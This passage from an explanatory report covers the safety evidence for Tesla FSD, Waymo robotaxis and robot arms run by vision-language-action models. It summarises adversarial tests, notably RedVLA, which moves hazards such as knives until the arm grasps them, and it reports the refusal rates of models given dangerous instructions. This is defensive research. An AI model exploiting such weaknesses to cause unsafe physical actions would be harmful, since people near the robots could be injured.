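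ISO 21448 is voluntary in the United States, but NHTSA can seek a recall over a defect in performance even when no part has failed. NHTSA has narrowed its description of the alleged defect during the investigation. In 2024, it described FSD as failing to react appropriately to reduced visibility. Since March 2026, it has described FSD as failing to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Tesla could correct that with a better detector and a clearer alert, without adding radar. Jalopnik expects a software update of this kind, because Tesla cannot reactivate radar in cars it built without it. Such an update would not help FSD see through fog, so safety would still depend on the driver taking over.

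## Waymo's robotaxis, with several kinds of sensor and a record of miles driven

A Waymo robotaxi has no driver to take over when its cameras cannot see, so Waymo fits several kinds of sensor, and one can detect what another misses. Waymo also publishes how often its cars crash. Neither the extra sensors nor the crash record requires a model of how a street turns into an image. The record is now strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets they already use. It is much weaker evidence of their safety in rare conditions, on new roads or with new software, and in April 2026 one of the cars drove into floodwater that it had detected.

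### Three kinds of sensor

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars, with overlapping views out to 500 metres, according to Waymo (2024). In its announcement of the system's first driverless trips, Waymo (2026) says the cameras read signs and traffic lights and have built-in cleaners to remove rain and dirt. Waymo also says that short-range LiDARs add accurate distances to the camera images, and that radar tracks distance and speed in rain or snow.

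Engineers can combine data from several sensors early or late. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software matches the resulting lists of objects. Comparing the lists can reveal errors, but an object that leaves only a faint trace in each sensor's data may appear in none of them. In early fusion, one network receives all the measurements together. For example, the pinhole formula gives the pixel where each LiDAR point should appear, so the network gets a colour and a distance for the same spot. The network can combine faint traces, but a mistake in it affects the results from all the sensors. In 2025, Waymo described its software as using a learned encoder to fuse camera, LiDAR and radar data over time.

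### What a common cause does to redundancy

In the earlier fog example, two sensors often failed together, but even a rare common cause can undo most of the benefit of redundancy. If three sensors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 independently, all three miss the same one with a probability of 0.001³, or one in a billion. Now suppose that 1 per cent of each sensor's misses have a cause that blinds all three, such as wet snow packed over the sensor housings. The probability becomes

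0.01 × 0.001 + (0.99 × 0.001)³ ≈ 0.00001

That is one in 100,000, or 10,000 times worse. Nearly all of the risk comes from the first term, so a fourth sensor that the snow also covers would barely reduce it.

The common cause of a failure can also be in the software. If the training data contain no overturned lorries, the network may fail to recognise one even if all three sensors record it clearly. Waymo has not published a figure for how often its sensors miss the same object at the same time, and without that figure nobody can calculate the benefit of having three kinds of sensor.

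### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published rates. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts by a standard method that treats the human figure as exact.

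| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Airbag fired in the Waymo | 288 | 13 | 95% | 92–98% |

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For the any-injury figure, it also assumes that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes, which multiplies the benchmark by 1/(1 − 0.32) = 1.47. Without that correction, the expected number of human injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74 per cent.

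The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 of these in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers (95 per cent interval 60 to 75 per cent).

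The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas the IIHS benchmark, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. The IIHS benchmark covers a wider urban area and includes only crashes that the police recorded. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 47 per cent below the IIHS benchmark, compared with the 90 per cent reduction that Waymo reports. The IIHS comparison is harsh on Waymo because it counts minor Waymo injuries that the police might never have heard about and ignores how much of Waymo's driving is in the dense city centre. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but even this comparison favours Waymo.

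### Objections to the comparison

In January 2026, the transport writer David Zipper argued that nobody yet knew whether robotaxis were safer than human drivers (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). One common complaint was that Waymo's own researchers had done most of the analysis. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the data are public and outsiders could use them. The IIHS study has since largely answered this complaint for ordinary crashes.

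A better objection is that injuries may have fallen partly because some Waymos were empty. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injuries did.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog NYC (2026) considers being safer than this group too low a bar. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points are fair. Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a system "safe".

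A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans reached the opposite conclusion about deaths and serious injuries, putting Waymo's rate at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes objects that one incident makes up a third of the statistical case. If the case rests on three crashes, chance alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.

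### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

If crashes of some kind happen at a rate r per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5 per cent when rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n miles without such a crash, one can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below

3/n

In 2025, 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles on US roads, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Showing a lower rate would take 3/0.000000011, or about 273 million miles without a death. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that this might take 20 years. Waymo drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that rate the same distance would take about a year and a half.

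Waymo has driven almost that distance, but its driverless cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit an empty Waymo and other stationary vehicles. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another car. With two fatal crashes, the bound rises from 3/n to 6.3/n, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, which is twice the national rate. The bound would fall below the national rate at a total of about 570 million miles if there were no further deaths.

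The national rate is a poor match because it counts people killed instead of vehicles involved and includes freeways and country roads. On the streets in the IIHS study, human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Compared with that rate, two fatal crashes in 271 million miles would come close to showing an improvement, though Waymo does not yet claim to have reduced deaths.

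### New software and new cities

The formula assumes that the machine and the conditions are the same for every mile. Waymo's total combines miles driven with many versions of its software and two generations of sensors. The company defends this as normal practice in road-safety research, and it is reasonable for measuring the fleet's overall effect. But an update can introduce a fault that the earlier miles could not have revealed. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers cause 0.21 serious injuries per million miles. An update judged on its own record would therefore need about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show that it does better, and another update may replace it before then.

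New cities raise the same problem. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious injuries in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles without one. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is 3/8.6 = 0.35 per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.22. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 15 per cent chance of driving that far without a serious injury. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without a serious injury give an upper bound of 0.045 against a human benchmark of 0.15, which is convincing evidence of a lower rate.

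Waymo notes that none of the cities in the comparison has much snow, and it excludes freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them. Later, in July 2026, Waymo recalled cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists two possible causes: giving priority to avoiding other hazards, and failing to recognise the zone. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and others failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reports that California had already banned the company from its freeways.

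### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, drove into floodwater, which swept it into a creek (Ferrell (2026), *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*). Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" on a road with a 40 mph limit.

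The car therefore detected the water and classified the road as possibly impassable, but took the wrong action. According to the filing, the defect is that the software may slow for such water on faster roads without stopping. It is unclear whether the software also misjudged the depth, because Waymo left the section on the cause blank.

The water's depth would have been hard to judge. Muddy water hides the road from a camera, and LiDAR and car radar usually measure the surface at best, so all three sensors can detect a flood without showing how deep it is. A detailed map could help in estimating the depth. If the mapped road lies 60 centimetres below the waterline, the water is about 60 centimetres deep, provided the flood has not washed the road away.

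Stopping for all standing water would cause other problems. Earlier versions stopped in traffic at small puddles, and SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) suggests that slowing down instead was an overcorrection. This explanation is a guess, but Uber faced a similar choice in Tempe when it delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

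The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the accident, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how the cars respond to water. On 6 May, Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA told it to file an amended report describing that remedy.

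The restrictions, which can work only if a warning arrives before the flooding, did not keep every car out of water. In early May, a Waymo stalled on a wet road in Austin while people in the next lane drove through without difficulty, according to Traffic Technology Today. Service in San Antonio was still suspended on 12 May. After the recall, floodwater stranded several cars in Atlanta, one of them carrying a journalist, and Waymo paused service there too, according to RecentlyHeard's *Atlanta Waymos Stuck In Road Flooding Prompt Pause In Operations*, a repost of an Atlanta Journal-Constitution story.

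### Simulated sensor data for rare events

A company cannot wait for hundreds of real floods to test how its cars respond, so it simulates them. The simulators that need the least computing power leave out the sensors. *TeraSim* (2025) gives the driving software the exact position of every vehicle, so it tests only the software's decisions. In about 6,000 simulated runs, the open-source Autoware software crashed roughly 2,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver, even with perfect perception. Such a simulator could have exposed the wrong response to floodwater if someone had included a flood and defined stopping as the correct action.

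To test perception as well, developers need simulated sensor data. They can rebuild a recorded drive in three dimensions and compute what the sensors would have measured from a slightly different path, but this works only near places and events that a car has recorded. In February 2026, Waymo described a generative world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, a system that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's version produces matching camera and LiDAR data, and engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the car's own actions. Waymo's examples include a tornado and flooded streets. Unlike the small generators used for proofs, the model produces only individual test runs and does not bound what the real sensors might deliver.

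Developers usually check a simulator's realism by recreating a real drive and running the same perception network on both versions. Waymo researchers tested an earlier generator, SurfelGAN, this way in 2020, using a vehicle detector. Developers need to compare errors frame by frame, as well as how the car brakes and steers, because overall error rates can match even when the individual errors differ. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 20 of 1,000 real frames and in 20 of the 1,000 simulated ones, but only 5 of those frames are the same. The error rates match, but the simulator has failed to reproduce 15 of the 20 real misses.

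For a tornado, there is usually no real recording to compare with the simulation. Engineers can check parts of the scene, such as whether simulated rain reduces LiDAR returns as real rain does, but the combination is still an extrapolation. A flood test needs the right dynamics f as well as the right sensor map h, because a car in deep water can float and lose its grip. A simulator that generates realistic images of water but lets the car drive through it would make deep water seem safe to drive through.

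### Safety cases and UL 4600

Waymo does not rest its decision to release software on the crash record, which arrives too late for that. It relies on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The top claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Below it are narrower claims, each with its own support. For floods, the argument might run as follows:

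- The car detects water that it may be unable to cross.
- When it detects such water, it stops or turns back in time.
- Where either of these is doubtful, the operator keeps the car away.

In San Antonio, the first claim held and the second failed. Waymo's interim remedy strengthened the third claim, but the events in Austin and Atlanta cast doubt on it as well. Separating the claims makes it easier to see which evidence is missing. For example, more pictures of floods would support the first claim but not the second.

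UL 4600 is a voluntary US standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, first published in 2020. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard lists the hazards and design questions that a safety case has to address, including sensor limits, training data, changes in the environment and failures that redundant parts share. A developer can leave out some items but has to justify doing so. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or require a particular sensor or road test. To follow it, Waymo would have to give evidence that its three kinds of sensor fail independently, or account for any ways they don't.

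Assessors independent of the development team then look for gaps in the argument. The standard also requires the developer to keep checking the argument after release, using measurements called safety performance indicators. For floods, one indicator could be the number of times a car enters water too deep to cross safely. If the safety case claims that this never happens, a single event disproves it, however many miles the fleet has driven on dry roads.

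## Robot arms run by vision-language-action models

Some robot arms now receive a new task with each written instruction, whereas a robotaxi's safety case covers only driving. A vision-language-action model controls such an arm by turning camera images and the instruction into motions. Physical Intelligence, which develops these models for many kinds of robot, opened its latest ones to outside developers in a beta service in October 2026. In tests, moving a camera or blurring its picture often makes such models fail, and they will pick up a knife that lies on the object they were told to fetch. Factories usually fit a separate sensor that stops the arm, so that safety does not depend on the network.

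### From pictures to motions

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model of the same name with about 5 billion parameters. The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, and can also use frames from the past few seconds. An image encoder with 400 million parameters converts each 448-by-448-pixel picture into tokens, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process like words. The language model combines these tokens with the instruction and the measured positions of the robot's joints.

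A third network, the action expert, has 860 million parameters and uses the language model's internal values to produce a batch of 50 commands, called a chunk. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps. Suppose a command starts at 0.9 and the network estimates that the right value is 0.5 lower. If that estimate stayed the same, each step would lower the command by 0.1, and it would end at 0.4. In practice, the network makes a new estimate at every step.

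Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk of 50 commands covers one second. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 commands and then switches to a new chunk based on newer pictures, which limits how quickly it can react. If it executes 25 commands from each chunk and computing takes 0.24 seconds, the longest delay the team trained for, the arm may not respond for 0.74 seconds to a hand that appears just after a picture is taken. An arm moving at half a metre a second travels 37 centimetres in that time. The heavier UR5e arms carry out 20 commands a second, so they can take even longer to react.

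Older models work similarly. π0.5, which researchers have tested more widely, has a 3-billion-parameter vision-language network and also outputs 50 commands at a time, according to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026). Each command has seven numbers: three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper.

### What is left to verify

In the notation of the control loop, the controller is now

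(u₁, …, u₅₀) = C(o, ℓ, ξ)

where ℓ is the instruction and ξ is the random starting point. The observation o includes the earlier frames and the joint positions.

A vision-language-action model receives the arm's position but, like other end-to-end controllers, doesn't output an estimate of where a cup or a person is. This leaves no estimate to check with perception contracts, confusion matrices or conformal bounds. The task also varies with the instruction, so gripping a knife is correct if the arm was told to put the knife away but dangerous if it was told to fetch the cup beside it. Engineers can't list the relevant objects in advance either, because they can't predict everything a kitchen will contain.

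Nobody seems to have formally verified a closed loop containing a whole vision-language-action model, and the size of the models and their inputs makes it unlikely that anyone has. π0.7 has 36 times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition, which dealt with networks on their own rather than in closed loops. Four cameras with six frames each produce about 14 million numbers, while the colour version of the braking benchmark uses 3,072 per picture. Corsi and colleagues probably came closest, but they verified only the small network that chooses the movements. Evidence about the large models themselves comes from running them many times.

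### Moving the camera and blurring the picture

Much of this testing uses LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a single Franka arm. The best open models complete 93 to 98 per cent of the standard tasks. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's hardware and set-up, in 11 ways and at five levels of severity. It tested nine models over 881,500 episodes in total. Average success across the eight models tested on every task fell from 93.2 per cent to 91.4 at the mildest level, 76.7 at the middle level and 50.9 at the highest.

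The table gives success rates for four of the models, averaged over the five levels. OFT-Plus is OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on altered scenes and camera views.

| Change | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| Scene camera moved | 74.2% | 59.0% | 78.7% | 29.5% |
| Scene camera turned | 86.7% | 70.1% | 86.7% | 32.9% |
| Wrist camera shifted | 67.4% | 73.0% | 72.3% | 82.3% |
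| Camera-to-arm calibration rotated | 75.1% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 96.8% |
| Control rate changed | 84.6% | 66.1% | 65.3% | 55.7% |
| Robot's base shifted | 78.3% | 58.9% | 60.8% | 85.9% |
| Noise in reported hand position | 96.8% | 96.4% | 96.8% | 92.7% |

Moving the scene camera reduced success the most overall, cutting the average to 44.8 per cent at the middle level. A calibration error is harder to notice because it leaves the pictures unchanged but rotates every movement. With an error of 25 degrees, a 10-centimetre movement ends about 4 centimetres from its target. Most of the models output movements relative to the hand's current position, so these errors can add up. X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach, and rotated calibration barely affected it. However, it performed far worse than the other models in the table when the scene camera moved.

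In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also disturbed other parts of the system, testing 22 changes to the images, instructions, joint readings, commands and objects. Seven models succeeded in 79 to 97 per cent of undisturbed episodes and 40 to 63 per cent of disturbed ones. Covering 10 to 40 per cent of the image did the most harm on average, reducing the models' success rate to a third of its normal level. Adding objects to the table did the least harm, reducing the rate to 78 per cent of its normal level.

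The averages don't show that some models failed almost completely under certain conditions. With strong motion blur, π0.5 kept only 0.5 per cent of its normal success rate, while a model called TBD-VLA kept about 68 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT also kept only 0.5 per cent when one irrelevant clause was added to the instruction. Every model did worse as commands arrived later, and at the longest delay, five control steps, they kept between 16 and 45 per cent of their normal success rates.

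Errors in the hand position that the robot reports to the model were nearly harmless in LIBERO-RIG but were the second most damaging change in LIBERO-MOR. Chen and colleagues rotated the reported hand by larger amounts and ran every model with the same software and chunk length. Either choice might explain the difference. Until someone explains it, a developer cannot conclude from either result that a drifting joint sensor is harmless.

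Faults in the image signal can be just as severe. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, covered half of each picture with black horizontal lines, as a faulty video link might. This cut the success rate of π0.5 on the longest LIBERO tasks from 90 to 2 per cent. When they simulated water drops on the lens instead, the rate fell to 68 per cent.

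### Tests that count harm

A success rate doesn't distinguish a robot that drops a spoon from one that hits somebody's hand, because both fail the task. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore ended an episode as soon as the robot broke a safety rule, and reported collisions separately. They trained eight models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, then ran tests that included gripping objects safely, working with a simulated person, and moving around clutter or around a hand holding an object.

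π0.5 did best overall. In the hardest version of the hand test, with unfamiliar objects and postures, it completed 51.3 per cent of episodes and collided in 10 per cent. Many failures in the study involved no collision, because the arm halted, wavered until time ran out or went for the wrong object. A conventional motion planner that knew the exact position of everything succeeded in 87 per cent of episodes without a collision. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in perceiving the scene and choosing a path, since a safe path usually existed.

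Collision rates can rise while success rates hardly change. When the team rearranged the objects in the clutter test, π0.5's success rate fell from 58.0 to 56.3 per cent, but its collision rate rose from 2.7 to 6.3 per cent.

They also tested two larger-scope models, which reason about a scene but do not move the arm, by giving them pictures paired with dangerous instructions. One refused 80 per cent of openly malicious instructions but 20 per cent of the subtlest ones. The other refused 56 and 36 per cent, respectively. These rates don't show how often the models would refuse harmless requests.

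Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, searched deliberately for dangerous situations. They left the instruction unchanged and added one hazard, such as a knife, near the path the arm normally takes. If nothing dangerous happened, they moved the hazard from its position p towards the point x where the hand had come closest to it, or had closed its gripper:

p′ = p + α (x − p) / ‖x − p‖

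The step α was one centimetre, or less if a full step would have made objects overlap. Within ten steps, the search produced the intended unsafe behaviour in 65 to 95.5 per cent of episodes, depending on the model. Harm in ordinary use would be much rarer, because nobody would be searching for the most dangerous place for the knife. But some of these arrangements could occur by chance on a cluttered worktop. Even the starting positions, before any search, caused unsafe behaviour in 39 to 57 per cent of episodes.

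The more capable models behaved unsafely more often. OpenVLA completed 76.5 per cent of the normal tasks and behaved unsafely in 64.9 per cent of the altered scenes. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1 per cent of the normal tasks and behaved unsafely in 90.5 per cent of the altered scenes. A less capable model often fails before it reaches the hazard, so developers cannot assume that better task performance will make a robot safer.

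Zhang and colleagues also built a guard, a small network that reads the internal values of a model called π0 and halts the arm when it predicts danger. On familiar tasks, the guard cut unsafe behaviour from 90.9 to 31.4 per cent of episodes and lowered normal task success by 4 percentage points. On unfamiliar tasks, it cut unsafe behaviour from 98.3 to 46.7 per cent and reduced normal task success by 10 points. The guard is useful as an extra layer, but it is another learned component and misses far too much to protect people by itself.

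### How much the remedies recover

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues trained a separate network to restore damaged pictures before the robot's model receives them. In *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) instead adjusted the model while the arm was moving. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained the model on corrupted instructions and pictures, then retrained it on clean ones. The table gives success rates in simulation.

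| Remedy | Model and disturbance | Undisturbed | Disturbed | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring pictures | π0.5, half covered by lines | 90% | 2% | 87% |
| Restoring pictures | π0.5, random pixel noise | 90% | 87% | 79% |
| Restoring pictures | SmolVLA, black square in centre | 43% | 16% | 11% |
| Adapting during the task | SmolVLA, blur and fog | 71.5% | 43.9% | 53.2% |
| Adapting during the task | GR00T N1.7, blur and fog | 81.5% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
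| Training on corrupted data | OpenVLA, corrupted instructions | 70.3% | 47.1% | 68.1% |
| Training on corrupted data | OpenVLA, familiar picture changes | 70.3% | 47.0% | 51.3% |
| Training on corrupted data | OpenVLA, unfamiliar picture changes | 70.3% | 68.6% | 68.6% |

Restoration gives the largest recovery, but it made some results worse. On clean pictures, it lowered SmolVLA's success from 43 to 33 per cent. The restoring network learned from the same tasks and kinds of damage that the researchers tested. It has no information about what is behind a black square, so it fills the square with whatever was usually there in training. If a person's hand were behind the square, the restored picture might show an empty table.

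Lee and colleagues use the commands the robot has not yet carried out. If a chunk has 50 commands and the robot executes 25, the other 25 are a plan for what it would do next. When the picture suddenly blurs, the robot still has that plan, which was based on a clear picture. The software adjusts a small part of the model so that its new commands move closer to the old plan, then repeats this with each new chunk. This recovered about a third of the lost success in both models. It made almost no difference when the disturbance was present from the start, because there was no plan based on a clear picture. The old plan also doesn't account for a person who arrives after the blur begins. Verifying the network beforehand would be of limited value, because the software changes it during the task.

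Training helps mainly with the kinds of disturbance it includes. Under strong pixel noise, OpenVLA's success rate was 0.8 per cent, and Xie and colleagues' training raised it only to 1.0 per cent. A rival method trained on stronger noise reached 60.9 per cent. Likewise, OFT-Plus's extra training helped when the scene camera moved, but not when the calibration was wrong.

### From simulation to real arms

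LIBERO-RIG, LIBERO-MOR, LIBERO-Safety and the restoration study used only simulated arms. Cui, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator cannot fully reproduce contact forces, hardware delays or unpredictable people.

The limited tests on real robots mostly show the same trend as the simulations. Zhang and colleagues ran π0 and π0.5 on real Franka arms, which completed three ordinary tasks more than 90 per cent of the time. With a knife on the target object or cups in the way, the arms grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in over 80 per cent of trials. Each task had only ten trials, and the researchers chose where to put the hazards, but the danger clearly isn't limited to simulation.

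On a small real arm, Lee and colleagues raised average task progress, where 1 means a completed task, from 0.46 to 0.61 under digital blur and fog, and from 0.51 to 0.62 with the lights off or a camera covered with mesh. No method tested could stack blocks in the dark. After Xie and colleagues' training, a real arm succeeded in 6 of 10 carrot-moving trials with distorted colours, up from 2, but its success at placing a cube under normal conditions fell from 8 of 10 trials to 6.

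None of these studies repeats a large set of simulated conditions on a real arm, so nobody can use them to convert a simulated success rate into a real one. The newest models may also be more robust than those tested on LIBERO. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on many robots and homes, and report that it could fold a shirt with UR5e arms although its training included no laundry folding on those arms. This is good evidence that the model can adapt to a different robot, but it doesn't show that the model will avoid a person's hand.

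### A stop that does not depend on the network

Factories usually rely for safety on a much simpler device, such as a laser scanner near the floor that checks whether anything has entered a fixed zone around the robot. If something has, separate circuits slow or stop the arm, whatever the network commands. The scanner doesn't need to recognise a person, so its designers can test it thoroughly, and duplicated circuits let it detect many of its own faults. Safety functions on industrial robots commonly have to meet performance level d in the standard ISO 13849-1, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

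The zone must be large enough for the arm to stop before a person can reach it. A simplified version of the usual calculation is

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the arm's speed, T_r is the reaction time, T_s is the stopping time and B is the arm's braking distance. C allows for measurement error and for an arm stretched out above the scanner's beam. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres a second, the arm moves at 1, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm then stops in 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres. If C is 1.1 metres, the distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 1.1 = 2.2 metres. The calculation contains nothing about the network, so a model with 5 billion parameters needs no more space than a fixed program if the arm's speed limit is the same.

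The main standard is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and part 2 covers the complete installation, including tools and surroundings. The revision incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, which allows some of them to touch a person if the force and pressure stay low. These limits work when the engineers know what the robot will hold. A push of 50 newtons over a square centimetre may be harmless, but the same force through a knife point of one square millimetre produces a hundred times the pressure. Assessing the tool in advance is much harder when a model can pick up any object. A safety zone also doesn't protect objects inside it, so the arm can still pour water over a laptop.

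The zone is harder to define for a mobile robot because it has to move with the robot and cover an arm that may reach beyond the base, and because the stopping distance changes with the load and the floor. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. In a small kitchen, a person is nearly always within 2.2 metres, so a robot that stopped for everyone in that zone would rarely get any work done. A robot used there has to move slowly and gently or rely on perception that can distinguish a safe approach from a dangerous one.

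Humanoid robots also need power to stay upright, so cutting it makes a walking robot fall over, whereas a bolted-down arm stops with its brakes on. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall tipped over about its feet, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second. In 2025, an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance. Such a robot may have to step back, kneel or sit before it can switch off safely, so its emergency stop depends on its balance controller and on finding clear floor.
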